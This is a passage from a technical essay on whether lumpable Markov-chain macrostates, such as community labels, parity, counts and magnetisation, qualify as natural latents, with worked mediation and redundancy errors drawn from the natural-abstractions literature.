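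Rosas and colleagues also identify a coarser lumpable macrostate, which records only the size of the walker's community. Their illustration has two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. If links between communities are very weak, the size is almost perfectly redundant over moderate lags, but it is a poor mediator because the walker's earlier and later positions also share information about which community of that size it is in. Once the lag is long enough that the starting node no longer helps predict the walker's position within its community, the mediation error is about 1.5 bits. Both macrostates are lumpable and slow, but only the finer one captures all the information that persists.

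### Nearly completely decomposable chains

The community walk with strong internal links is a nearly completely decomposable chain, which consists of several separate Markov chains joined by rare transitions. Researchers have long studied such chains for other reasons. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) describes the links between the separate chains with a small number ε and treats each separate chain as a natural candidate for a block. According to *On Mixed-Precision Iterative Methods and Analysis for Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Processes* (2025), nearly completely decomposable chains often arise in computer systems because designers build these systems from modules, and components interact much more within a module than across modules.

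Herbert Simon and Albert Ando developed the theory behind these chains. *HSC* (2017), which applies it to clustering, describes the central result in terms of eigenvalues. A chain with several weakly linked blocks has several eigenvalues close to one. If the other eigenvalues are small enough, each block reaches a local equilibrium long before the whole chain reaches equilibrium.

Mediation requires something close to local equilibrium. Once a block has settled, the walker's position within it no longer depends on where in the block it started. If the walker has also had little chance to leave, the block label is redundant. Suitable lags are therefore longer than the time the blocks take to settle and shorter than the time the chain takes to move between them. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* makes the similar point that aggregate descriptions of such systems are accurate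 only over durations that the dynamics determine.

The eigenvalues in the examples show the same separation. The two-bit chain has eigenvalues 1, 0.9998, 0.8 and about 0.8, and the first two belong to the slow bit. In the 100-node network with the strongest internal links, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.999 and 98 copies of 0.490. Raising this network's transition matrix to the tenth power leaves the first two almost unchanged and reduces the rest to less than 0.001, so the ten-step matrix is very close to a rank-two matrix. Zhang and Wang's rank test for aggregatable chains therefore nearly succeeds at lag 10, although it fails at lag 1.

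Near-decomposability and lumpability don't imply each other. Oz has a lumpable grouping but no slow blocks. A nearly decomposable chain might allow exits only from certain states in each block, as in a building where people can leave a room only through its door. Its block label fails the Kemeny–Snell condition, but only slightly, because the closure error can't exceed H(Z_{t+1} | Z_t), which is small when exits are rare.

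### Long-range and short-range predictions

In an early essay, *Example: Markov Chain*, Wentworth constructs a macrostate by taking the state at time t and discarding any information that doesn't help to predict states at least m steps later, for some fairly large m. In practice, this means merging states that lead to approximately the same distribution after m steps. The rows of the m-step transition matrix within each block are then nearly identical, which makes the mediation error small at lag m.

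His example has six states. From state 1 the chain can stay put or enter one of two groups, {2, 3, 4} or {5, 6}, which it then never leaves. State 6 always leads to state 5, and state 5 usually leads to state 6 but occasionally repeats. Each repeat shifts the alternation between 5 and 6 by one step, so after a long enough time an observer can't tell which of the two states the chain started in.

Wentworth therefore merges states 5 and 6 into block B and uses state 6 to represent the block when the model has to generate a microstate. Suppose the chain is in state 6 at time t − 1. It moves to 5 at time t and will probably return to 6 at time t + 1. The abstract model records only that the chain is in B at time t, so it treats the chain as being in 6 and predicts state 5 at time t + 1. This short-range prediction is wrong, although the model's long-range predictions remain accurate.

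For example, suppose state 5 leads to 6 with probability 0.9 and repeats with probability 0.1. A chain in state 6 is back there two steps later with probability 0.9, but the abstract model gives that outcome probability zero. After 50 steps, the probability of being in state 6 is 47.6% if the chain started there and 47.1% if it started in state 5, so merging the two states barely affects the prediction at that distance.

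The grouping is lumpable, so it also predicts the block correctly from the first step. The errors arise only when someone uses the block to predict a microstate at short range, because that prediction depends on mediation, which improves as the lag grows.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth later generalised the idea that only some information survives over long ranges. *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M_0 be the original message and M_n the version after n whispers. Each player hears only the previous version, so the messages form a Markov chain, and the mutual information I(M_0; M_n) can't increase as n grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. Far enough down the line, each whisper therefore loses almost no information about M_0.

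The theorem also describes how this information survives. Suppose that M_{n+1} gives exactly as much information about the original message as M_n does. Whenever two versions can occur together, they must then imply the same probabilities for the original. Let f_n(M_n) stand for that whole set of probabilities, P(M_0 | M_n). Then

f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})

with probability one. This is a deterministic constraint of the kind that an exact natural latent requires. If the players garble the words but always preserve the length of the message, for example, length is a conserved quantity and can carry information down a line of any length.

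The argument requires the variables to form a Markov chain and the initial information to be finite. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives a formal proof for variables that are discrete or have probability densities. The transition rule can differ between steps, and the chain need not be stationary.

The constraint may hold only in the limit. Wentworth illustrates this with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length, each with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and discards the original. They then copy each new piece twice in the same way, and so on. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length changes less each round because the errors increasingly cancel. After many rounds, the strings together give as much information about the original's length as one measurement with an error of standard deviation σ.

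Suppose the original length has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10σ. Doubling the number of strings each round preserves about 3.3 bits of information about that length indefinitely. If each round instead makes only one copy, the errors accumulate, leaving 0.5 bits after 100 rounds and 0.007 bits after 10,000. Copying information into many places can therefore preserve it even when every copy is noisy.

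*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to the essay by Chan and colleagues, warns against reading too much into the theorem, which places no limit on how much information survives and applies even to a chain that preserves everything. The surviving quantity therefore need not be a simple summary such as a temperature. The constraint might also fail at every finite step, as it does for the strings, where the average changes slightly at each step.

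The theorem also does not guarantee a natural latent between the first and last variables. Let M_0 be a fair coin toss, let M_1 be a copy that is wrong with probability 0.1, and let every later variable copy M_1 perfectly. Every later variable gives 0.531 bits of information about M_0. The copied value is an exact natural latent between any two of the later variables, but not between M_0 and a later variable, because M_0 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem describes what distant variables reveal about M_0. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Leon Lang doubted that the theorem also shows which information in M_0 is needed to predict distant variables.

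### From lags to distances

The theorem's variables can be ordered in space instead of time. Wentworth's main example is inferring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. We can draw a series of nested shells around the toaster. If physical influences travel only between neighbouring regions, anything that links the inside of a shell to the outside has to pass through the shell. The shells then form a Markov chain, and the number of shells between two regions corresponds to the lag.

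The two-bit example also works in space, if each site in a long row copies two bits from the site to its left, with error probabilities of 0.0001 for the first bit and 0.1 for the second. The table of errors for the two-bit chain then applies with distance in place of time. The first bit is a good natural latent between sites 20 apart, a poor one between neighbours, and almost useless between sites 10,000 apart.

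When the chain runs across shells instead of through time, lumpability means that one shell's macrostate predicts the next shell's macrostate as well as the first shell's full state does. A macrostate can carry information far through time without carrying it across space, and vice versa. If every cell in a row holds the result of its own coin toss and never changes it, the pattern lasts forever, but one cell gives no information about its neighbours. The two displays that share a new random colour every second show the reverse, since their colours always match but give no information about the next colour.

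For a gas in a sealed box, Wentworth takes the variables to be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Chaos erases the molecular details, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay fixed, so they carry the long-range information. Physicists use these same quantities to describe the gas.

### Conserved and nearly conserved macrostates

Rosas and colleagues show that any conserved quantity is informationally closed, because its present value determines its future values. They also note that a Markov chain has conserved quantities that vary from one run to another only if its states divide into separate regions that the chain can't leave. The conserved quantity then indicates which region the chain is in.

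In a finite stationary chain, therefore, only information about the region and phase survives at very long lags. A region has a phase if the chain visits its states in a fixed cycle of groups. Either the earlier or the later state is enough to determine the region and phase, so their redundancy error is zero at every lag. Given both, the later state carries less and less information about the rest of the starting state as the lag grows, and the mediation error approaches zero.

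Any other macrostate that remains a natural latent at arbitrarily long lags must contain the same information as the region and phase. Its redundancy error can't fall as the lag grows, so the error must be zero at every lag, and the macrostate can contain only information that the chain never loses. To mediate, it must contain all of that information. A conserved macrostate may not, since a conserved parity, for example, may be only one of many bits that survive.

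The urn model with 100 balls has one region and two phases, which correspond to odd and even counts. The parity of the count has a mediation error of 92.4 bits at lag 1, which falls to about 0.0004 bits after 300 moves. The full count is also lumpable and mediates well at long lags, but it becomes a poor redundant variable because all the information in it except parity fades.

Most macrostates are not exactly conserved, so information about their current value fades over time. If a macrostate is lumpable, the eigenvalue of its own transition matrix with the largest absolute value, other than 1, sets the rate. In Oz this eigenvalue is −1/4 for the Nice/Bad macrostate, so today's value gives less than a millionth of a bit of information about the value five days later. For the slow bit in the two-bit chain it is 0.9998, so most of the information survives for hundreds of steps.

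Chan and colleagues argue that these finite ranges matter more in practice than the infinite limit. In their example, a gear's rotation speed is useful to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. They ask whether abstractions occur at clearly separate scales or blend smoothly into one another. In their appendix, they suggest looking for plateaus, which are ranges of lags over which I(X_0; X_T) hardly falls.

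The two-bit chain has such a plateau. The information its microstates share falls from 1.53 bits at lag 1 to 1.00 at lag 10, as W becomes nearly independent of its earlier value, and then by only 0.08 bits over the next 90 steps. A plateau suggests a natural latent but doesn't prove there is one. The coin that was copied once with errors and then perfectly also has a plateau, at 0.531 bits, but there is no natural latent between its two ends.

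A chain can have several plateaus, each with its own natural latent. Suppose we add a third bit to the two-bit chain that flips with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step. At lag 20, the natural latent is the pair of slower bits, with a redundancy error of 0.021 bits. By lag 50,000, the middle bit is also nearly independent of its starting value, and the natural latent is the slowest bit alone, with a redundancy error of 0.006 bits. Every bit and every combination of bits is lumpable, so lumpability doesn't indicate which macrostate to use at a given lag.

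## Parity: a lumpable macrostate that no part of the system reveals

When the parts are groups of components at one moment, such as the two halves of a row of coins, lumpability constrains natural latents even less than it does across time. The Kemeny–Snell condition does not involve components, whereas redundancy depends on which component carries which information.

Numbers without a named source are again worked out here.

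### Renaming the microstates

In the earlier example, two displays share a colour and each shows a random digit. If the digits can only be 0 or 1, there are eight equally likely microstates. The colour is lumpable and is an exact natural latent between the displays.

Now suppose we rewire the displays so that the right-hand one shows only its digit, and the left-hand one shows its own digit and an arrow. The arrow points up if the colour is red and the right-hand digit is 0, or if the colour is green and the right-hand digit is 1. Otherwise it points down. Each of the eight microstates still has its own appearance, so the rewiring relabels the states without changing the numbers in the transition matrix, and the colour is still lumpable.

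Neither display alone now reveals the colour. An up arrow could mean red with a 0 or green with a 1, and these are equally likely, so the redundancy error rises from 0 to 1 bit. The mediation error also rises from 0 to 1 bit, because anyone who knows the colour can work out the right-hand digit from the arrow.

The same thing can happen to any chain. A one-to-one renaming of the microstates reorders the rows, columns and blocks of the transition matrix together, so the totals that must match for lumpability do not change. We could write the microstate's full name on one component and leave the others blank, and the blank components would carry no information about the macrostate. Therefore, no condition on the transition matrix and the blocks alone can guarantee redundancy across components, unless the macrostate is a constant.

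Most renamings hide the macrostate from parts of the system nearly as well as the engineer's does. The essay *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* considers a random function that turns a million input bits into one output bit. Someone who knows all but 50 of the input bits still knows almost nothing about the output. Suppose a system has 100 bits, all 2^100 microstates are equally likely, and a lumpable macrostate divides them into two equal blocks. If we shuffle the names of the microstates at random, the macrostate becomes a random function of the bits. Either half of the bits then gives, on average, less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the macrostate.

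One reply is that the parts of a real system are not arbitrary. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents whose concepts they compare already agree on how to divide the system. When Chan and colleagues objected that the definitions depend on the choice of variables, Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing a system into patches of nearby things. Chan and colleagues doubted that this was enough, since physicists also describe a set of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and the centre of mass involves every particle. Locality rules out the rewired displays, where the arrow depends on a digit somewhere else, but a lumpable macrostate can fail just as badly when every component is an ordinary local object.

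### The finest and coarsest groupings

Two groupings are lumpable in every Markov chain. One gives each microstate its own block, so no block has two rows to compare. The other puts all the microstates in a single block, so every row's total over that block is 1. Rosas and colleagues show that a system's informationally closed macrostates form a lattice ordered by coarseness, and these two groupings are its finest and coarsest members.

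If each microstate has its own block, the macrostate is the microstate, so it always mediates. Its redundancy error is the uncertainty about the rest of the system that remains when one part is known. For a row of 100 independent fair coins split into halves, the error is 50 bits for either half. The error is zero only if each part determines the whole system.

With a single block, the macrostate is a constant, so it is always redundant. Its mediation error is the total dependence between the parts, so it mediates only if they are independent. If the parts give some information about each other but do not determine each other, both groupings fail.

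### The parity of randomly flipped bits

Rosas and colleagues use a version of the urn model, with n balls, in which the chosen ball changes urns only with probability q. If we write each ball's position as a bit, each step picks a random bit and flips it with probability q. The parity of the bits is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the parity changes with probability q from every microstate. Parity is therefore lumpable for every q.

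In the long run, all 2^n microstates are equally likely, so the bits at any one moment are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who sees all but one of them still has one full bit of uncertainty about the parity, the same as before looking, because the parity depends on the missing bit. The same is true for every proper subset of the bits, for any n.

Parity is also a poor mediator. With two bits, learning that the parity is even tells the observer that the bits are equal, although they were independent before. For two halves G and H of a longer row,

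I(X_G; X_H | Z) = H(X_G | Z) − H(X_G | X_H, Z) = n/2 − (n/2 − 1) = 1 bit.

Given parity alone, every pattern in G is equally likely. Knowing the contents of H as well rules out half of those patterns, so the mediation error is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if each of the n bits is a separate part. If at least one bit is in neither group, the mediation error falls to zero, but the redundancy error remains 1 bit.

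Information that several components carry together, but none carries alone, is called synergistic. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (Ruthenis, 2025) describes it as effectively the opposite of redundant information, because conditioning on it creates dependence between components instead of removing it. The bits are independent at a single moment, so their exact natural latent at that moment is a constant. Both errors are zero for the constant and 1 bit each for parity.

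Parity fails weak redundancy too, because if one bit is missing, the others give no information about it. The number of ones is also a lumpable macrostate of the same bits, but half of the bits give at least a rough estimate of it.

### The same parity across time

Commenters on *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* disagree about a similar example. One imagines a long row of fair coins and a law of physics that turns over a random selection of them at each step, always an even number, so the parity never changes. This commenter argues that parity is still not a natural latent for the coins at one moment, because it fails both mediation and redundancy. Another replies that parity plays the same role as energy in a gas, since the coins are later spread over the half of all arrangements that have the original parity.

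The first commenter and the reply are both right, but they choose different parts. The first commenter takes the parts to be individual coins at one moment, while the reply takes them to be the whole row at two times. Under the proposed law, each coin turns with probability about 1/3. For the whole row of 100 coins, parity's mediation error is 8.2 bits after one step and about 0.001 bits after five, and its redundancy error is always zero. Parity is therefore an excellent natural latent between states of the row five steps apart, though it is useless as one between individual coins.

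The flipping bits behave in the same way when q = 1, which gives the original urn model, with its alternating and perfectly redundant parity. With four bits, the errors are:

| Lag | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0 |

At lag 2, for example, someone who knows only the original parity must consider eight equally likely microstates, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the original microstate has 2.75 bits of uncertainty, because the system returns to that microstate with probability 1/4 and reaches each of the six microstates that differ from it in two places with probability 1/8. The mediation error is the difference, 0.25 bits.

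Parity can be a natural latent only if q is very close to 1 (or parity is conserved in some other way). When flips are rare, parity still changes whenever any bit changes, so it flips n times as often as an individual bit. With four bits and q = 0.01, the redundancy error has reached 0.99 bits at lag 100, while the mediation error is still 1.1 bits. Information about the parity is lost before information about the details, but a natural latent has to outlast the details.

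Conservation is not sufficient either. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update at once according to a fixed local rule. In rule 150, each cell's new value is the parity of the old values of the cell and its two neighbours, with the ends of the row joined to make a ring. Rosas and colleagues show that the parity of the whole ring never changes, because every old value contributes to exactly three new ones, and three copies of a bit have the same parity as one.

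Rule 150 is deterministic, unlike the coin-turning law. If the number of cells is not a multiple of 3, different microstates also have different successors, so the later microstate determines the earlier one. (In a ring whose length is a multiple of 3, the repeating pattern 110 and the row of all zeros both lead to all zeros.) The microstates at the two times therefore share n bits of information, and parity accounts for one of them. With ten cells, parity's mediation error is 9 bits at both lag 1 and lag 1,000, because the automaton never loses information about the earlier microstate. The exact natural latent between the two times is the whole microstate.

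A one-way scrambling can instead make parity trivial. Under rule 60, each cell's new value is the parity of its old value and one neighbour's. Each old value contributes to two new values, so the total is even after the first step for any starting pattern. Rosas and colleagues classify this parity as a conserved quantity that computes nothing. Only one parity value can occur after that step, so this is again the single-block grouping.

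### Synergy as a sign of emergence

Another theory of macrostates, presented in *Reconciling emergences* (2020), uses this kind of synergy to define emergence. A feature of a system is causally emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no group of up to k components gives. A system has such a feature exactly when its components together give synergistic information about its future. The proof uses the whole microstate as the feature, though the paper notes that the microstate is rarely a good representation of what has emerged, because it also contains uninteresting details.

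*Greater than the parts* (2021), a review of this approach, describes a stronger form called causal decoupling, which it associates with "persistent synergies". A decoupled feature predicts the future of the whole system but not of any small group of its components. Parity under the coin-turning law is about as decoupled as a variable can be. It predicts its own future perfectly but gives no information about any later group of n − 1 coins, and no earlier group of n − 1 coins gives any information about it.

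A theory that counts persistent synergy and a theory that requires redundancy between components will therefore rank the same lumpable macrostate in opposite ways. Their rankings can agree when the parts are instead the whole system at two times, because parity can then be recovered from either part.

### Dogs, atoms and the search for an intermediate condition

Ruthenis, a researcher in agent foundations, pointed out in an online discussion with Wentworth that ordinary objects such as dogs present a difficulty similar to parity. The state of a single atom is compatible with a dog, a cat or an elephant, so "this is a dog" is not redundant across atoms but appears to be synergistic information about many of them. Using chunks larger than atoms often helps, especially if they contain DNA, but not always. For example, a precisely engineered nanomachine might have an appendage whose position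 is the same whether the machine is travelling or extracting resources.

Ruthenis considered taking the parts to be successive frames of a three-dimensional video, since each frame would show the dog. The same switch from components to times solves the problem with parity. But he found this approach unambitious, because many familiar abstractions seem to describe how components are arranged at one moment.

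Wentworth agreed that strong redundancy is too strict, since nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom. Weak redundancy is too weak a condition, because we could lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He suggested that the right condition might involve small random subsets, perhaps 2% of the atoms. If most such subsets reveal the latent, one would hope to prove that the atoms' joint distribution, given the latent, has some simple factored form.

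Wentworth explained that the obvious version of this idea fails because of constructions based on XOR, the operation that gives the parity of two bits. These can hide information so that any 2% of the components reveal it but smaller groups reveal nothing about it. He thought such a construction needs components with exponentially large entropy, so a reasonable limit on their size might save the result.

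Components don't need to be large to hide information in this way. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, Ruthenis cites Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, which divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them determine it and any k − 1 give no information about it. The scheme picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and each share is the polynomial's value at another point. With 1,000 shares and a threshold of 20, arithmetic modulo the prime 1,009 is enough, so each share has just under 10 bits.

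Shamir's scheme still does not rule out Wentworth's hope. Any 20 shares determine the entire polynomial as well as the secret, and the polynomial determines every share, so the polynomial mediates perfectly between the shares. An observer who keeps everything that a 2% sample reveals would have a good latent.

A harder case is a row of 1,000 single bits with 500 randomly chosen parity checks, each of which requires a certain set of bits to contain an even number of ones. For nearly every choice of checks, any 40 of the bits are independent fair coins. Two separate samples of 20 bits therefore share no information, and only a constant can be recovered from both. But the checks reduce the entropy of the row from 1,000 bits to 500, which leaves 500 bits of dependence that a constant does not explain. A limit on the size of the components would not exclude this case, since each component is a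 single bit. Wentworth's condition would also have to forbid checks that involve many components, or allow them as part of the "simple form", which he left unspecified.

Ruthenis has since argued that no fixed percentage can work for dogs, because the number of atoms needed depends on where they are. A contiguous sample that contains a strand of DNA can be much smaller than one of atoms scattered around the body. He proposes building abstractions in levels. The shape of a skull or the sequence of a DNA strand is synergistic information about its atoms, and "dog" is a natural latent over several such features, each of which reveals it.

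This works only if the observer already knows what kind of object is present. A dog's head might belong to a statue, so we can infer a living dog from it only if we assume the object is an ordinary animal. In Ruthenis's account, the kind of object is a synergistic fact, and knowing it creates the redundancy that the next latent depends on.

Suppose the coins follow the coin-turning law and the observer knows that the total parity is even. The left and right halves of the row must then have the same parity. This shared parity is an exact natural latent between the halves, because it can be computed from either half and the halves are independent given it. It is also lumpable, because the chance of turning an odd number of coins in the left half is the same for every arrangement. If the observer doesn't know the total parity, the halves are independent and the parity of a half is no longer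 a natural latent between them.

Ruthenis's scheme still lacks precise definitions of synergistic and redundant variables. It describes two independent bits with three variables, the bits and their XOR, so it counts some information twice. It also requires a search through every subset of the components, which is impossible for a system as large as a dog.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggested listing the groups of components that each determine the latent on their own, instead of trying to separate synergy from redundancy. For strong redundancy, the list contains every single component, and for weak redundancy it contains every group of all but one component. A dog would have an irregular list in between, with some small groups and some large ones. This accommodates his point about DNA, but it does not specify which lists are good enough for a useful abstraction.

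*Shannon invariants* (2025) replaces the list with averages. Its average degree of redundancy measures how far information is available from several components separately, and its average degree of vulnerability measures how far it depends on components that cannot be lost. For a macrostate Z, these can be calculated as

Σ I(X_i; Z) / I(X; Z) and Σ I(X_i; Z | all other components) / I(X; Z).

A bit copied into all n components has a redundancy of n and a vulnerability of 0, while the parity of n fair bits has a redundancy of 0 and a vulnerability of n. Redundancy and vulnerability identify these two extremes, but they can't locate a threshold between them. For example, a secret that any 20 of 1,000 shares reveal scores zero on both measures, and so does one that requires 900 shares.

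The choice among these proposals doesn't matter for parity. Only the complete set of bits determines parity, so it fails any condition that requires at least one smaller group to reveal the latent.

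## Counts and averages in systems of interchangeable parts

People usually summarise a row of bits by counting the ones or taking an average, rather than by its parity. Counts are among the most common lumpable macrostates, since any system whose rules treat its components alike has one. The count also looks like a better candidate for a natural latent than parity, but the exact count usually fails both mediation and redundancy between two halves of a system. Rounding it is the obvious fix, but that usually breaks lumpability.

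Figures without a named source are worked out here. Most of those for large systems use normal approximations.

### Why symmetry makes counts lumpable

In the urn model, exchanging the labels of two balls changes the microstate but not the rules. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* calls a Markov chain dynamically equivariant if applying the same relabelling g to the present and the next microstate leaves the transition probability unchanged:

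p(g·x_{t+1} | g·x_t) = p(x_{t+1} | x_t).

The orbit of a microstate is the set of microstates that the relabellings can turn it into. The orbits divide the microstates into blocks, and the paper proves that the macrostate recording the current orbit is informationally closed.

The proof is a row check. Let x and g·x be two microstates in the same orbit. By symmetry, the probability of moving from g·x to a microstate y equals the probability of moving from x to g⁻¹·y, the microstate that g turns into y. As y runs through the members of a block, g⁻¹·y runs through the same members, possibly in a different order. The total probability of moving into the block is therefore the same from x as from g·x, which is what the Kemeny–Snell condition requires.

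If every exchange of balls is allowed, two arrangements lie in the same orbit exactly when urn A holds the same number of balls in both. The count therefore identifies the orbit, and Chakraborty gives this symmetry as the reason the count is lumpable. The argument applies to any components, such as molecules, voters or neurons, provided that the rules don't distinguish one component from another.

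Allowing fewer relabellings gives smaller orbits and a more detailed macrostate. If balls 1 to 50 can exchange labels only among themselves, and likewise balls 51 to 100, the macrostate is a pair of counts, one for each group, and it is also lumpable. The urn model is also unchanged when the two urns swap names, and including this symmetry makes the macrostate coarser by merging a count of k with a count of N − k.

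### The count across two halves of a gas

The urn model is a simple picture of a gas. The balls are particles, the urns are two connected chambers, and the count is the number of particles in the first chamber. At equilibrium, each particle is equally likely to be in either chamber, independently of the others. Let the parts be two halves of the list of particles, so that each part says where half of the particles are. (The parts are not the two chambers.)

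With four particles, the count takes the values 0 to 4 with probabilities 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, and its entropy is 2.03 bits. Someone who sees the first two particles still doesn't know how many of the other two are in the first chamber. That number is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the redundancy error is 1.5 bits.

The count also creates dependence between the halves. If it is 2 and the first half has both of its particles in the first chamber, the second half must have none there. When the two halves are independent and together make up the whole system, the mediation error is

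I(X_G; X_H | Z) = H(Z | X_G) + H(Z | X_H) − H(Z),

which is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2.03 = 0.97 bits.

These errors grow with the size of the system, even though half of the particles in a large system give a very accurate estimate of the fraction in the first chamber. With 1,000 particles, the count has an entropy of about 6.0 bits, a redundancy error of 5.5 bits and a mediation error of 5.0 bits. The growth follows from Chakraborty's approximation for the entropy of the count, ½ log₂(πeN/2). Halving the number of unknown particles lowers this entropy by only half a bit, so half of the system always gives about half a bit of information about the count.

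An observer who knows only that the system is at equilibrium expects 500 particles in the first chamber, give or take 16. After the observer sees half of the system's particles, their best estimate still has an error of about 11. Both errors are small percentages of the count, so seeing half of the particles makes the estimate only slightly more precise in percentage terms.

Smaller groups greatly improve mediation. The table gives the errors of the count of all 1,000 particles between two separate groups of equal size:

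| Size of each group | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the particles | 5.03 | 5.53 |
| 25% | 0.085 | 5.82 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 5.95 |
| 1% | 0.00007 | 6.02 |

When the two groups are halves of the system, subtracting one half's count from the total gives the other half's count exactly. When some particles belong to neither group, their unknown positions make this calculation less precise, and if each group is only 1% of the system, one group's count gives almost no information about the other's, even when the total is known. The mediation error is therefore low, but the total contributes little to this, since the groups were already independent before conditioning on it. Redundancy gets worse with such small groups, because ten particles provide only 0.007 bits about the total.

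By contrast, the more detailed macrostate that records a separate count for each half mediates exactly between the halves, but either half leaves 5.5 bits of uncertainty about the other half's count. The exact natural latent is still a constant, as it was for the parity macrostate.

### Exact frequencies and the bias behind them

Components often do have something in common, such as the unknown bias of a coin or die. The bias of a die approximately satisfies both conditions for a natural latent, but the exact frequencies of many rolls fail both, even in the version that uses weak redundancy. When Wentworth and Lorell first set out the mathematics of natural latents, they warned against assuming that observed frequencies are a good natural latent just because they estimate the bias.

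They argue that someone who knows the exact frequencies and all but one of the rolls can work out the missing roll by seeing which outcome's count is one short. The size of the problem is easy to calculate for a coin flipped 1,000 times, if every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand. For an observer who has seen 999 flips, the last one adds 0.72 bits of information about the total number of heads but only 0.0007 bits about the bias. The last flip and the other 999 also share 0.72 bits given the exact total, but none given the bias.

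The low-order digits of the total cause the problem. Suppose two batches of 1,000 flips give 1,247 heads altogether. The leading digits indicate a bias of about 0.62, which both batches reflect. The final digits depend on luck and don't help predict further flips. But someone who knows that the first batch had 630 heads can use them to work out that the second had exactly 617. Someone who knew only the bias would estimate 620, give or take 15.

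Between these two batches, the exact total has a redundancy error of 6.1 bits and a mediation error of 5.1. The bias has a mediation error of zero. Its redundancy error is harder to measure because an exact bias has infinitely many digits, which no finite batch can fully determine. A fairer measure is how much information about the bias a second batch adds to the first. This is about 0.5 bits whatever the batch size, because doubling the data always narrows the estimate by the same factor.

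Wentworth and Lorell replace the observed frequencies with a random draw from the posterior distribution of the bias given the rolls. This draw has the same joint distribution with the rolls as the true bias does, so it mediates equally well. Its small random error is essential because it removes the low-order digits that would otherwise reveal the missing roll.

This remedy doesn't work for a macrostate, because a macrostate is a function of the microstate and has no randomness of its own. The gas at equilibrium is an extreme case, since the "bias" is already known to be 1/2. All the leading digits of the count are then predictable, and an observer could learn only about random fluctuations from the exact count.

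### Rounding the count

Without added noise, a macrostate can discard low-order digits only by merging neighbouring counts into one block. The median in Wentworth and Lorell's example is an extreme case, since it records only which side is in the majority. Its redundancy error of 0.058 bits comes almost entirely from nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a prior probability of 0.06.

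Finer rounding preserves more of the 3.88 bits of information that the two batches share. In the table, the parts are the two batches, and the latent is the first batch's fraction of heads, rounded.

| Latent | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side | 0.058 | 2.94 |
| Fraction in ten equal ranges | 0.44 | 1.0 |
| Fraction in a hundred equal ranges | 2.8 | below 0.1 |
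| Exact count in the first batch | 6.1 | 0 |

No row has two small errors. Wide ranges leave too much shared information unexplained, and narrow ones include digits that depend on chance. Larger batches do not remove this trade-off. With 100,000 flips in each batch and a hundred ranges, the errors are 0.46 and 1.0 bits, much the same as for ten ranges above. But the two batches now share 7.2 bits, so the rounded fraction accounts for a larger proportion of the shared information. This is one sense in which an estimate of the bias becomes a better natural latent as the batches grow.

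Wentworth and Lorell also prefer large batches to single flips because their proven error bound increases with the number of parts.

Rounding can also make a macrostate non-lumpable when the components change over time. Suppose the macrostate of the gas with four particles records only whether the first chamber has fewer particles than the second, the same number or more. This merges the counts into the blocks {0, 1}, {2} and {3, 4}. From a count of 0, the next move must bring a particle into the first chamber, so the count becomes 1, which is in the same block. From a count of 1, it moves to 2 with probability 3/4. The macrostate isn't lumpable because the two counts in the lowest block have different chances of reaching the middle one. Its closure error is 0.20 bits.

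The same thing happens in almost any block of neighbouring counts. The system can leave the block at the next step only from a count at the edge, so its chance of leaving depends on where in the block it is. With 1,001 particles, the majority chamber has a closure error of 0.12 bits.

For the gas, this loss brings little gain in redundancy. Knowing where half of the particles are still leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about which chamber holds the majority, out of a possible 1 bit. Rounding made the coin's majority nearly redundant because both batches reflected the same unknown bias, but the gas's two halves share no such bias.

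Some ways of merging counts preserve lumpability, such as grouping them by parity. Because the chambers are symmetric, merging k with N − k also works, and the macrostate then records how uneven the split is but not which chamber is fuller. Unlike ordinary rounding, both merges put distant counts in the same block.

### Magnets in which every spin affects every other

The particles in the urn model have independent positions because they do not interact, whereas the parts of a magnet do. The Curie–Weiss model, or mean-field Ising model, has n spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1), and every spin interacts equally with every other. According to *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025), physicists introduced the mean-field approximation to explain spontaneous magnetisation, and the approximation is exact in this model.

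The macrostate is the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins. *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) shows that the energy depends on the spins only through m. The inverse temperature β is measured in units where its critical value is 1. Above the critical temperature (β < 1), the magnet is disordered and its most likely magnetisation is zero. Below it (β > 1), the magnet is ordered. The spins mostly align, which gives the magnet a direction even without an external field.

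Levin, Luczak and Peres (2007), in *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model*, study a chain that updates one randomly chosen spin at a time, setting it to up with a probability that depends on the average of the other spins. When the magnetisation is s, the chain picks an up spin with probability (1 + s)/2, and the chance that this spin then turns down depends only on s. The corresponding probabilities for down spins also depend only on s, so the magnetisation is a Markov chain from any starting configuration. The spin chain is therefore lumpable by magnetisation at every temperature, as the symmetry argument predicts.

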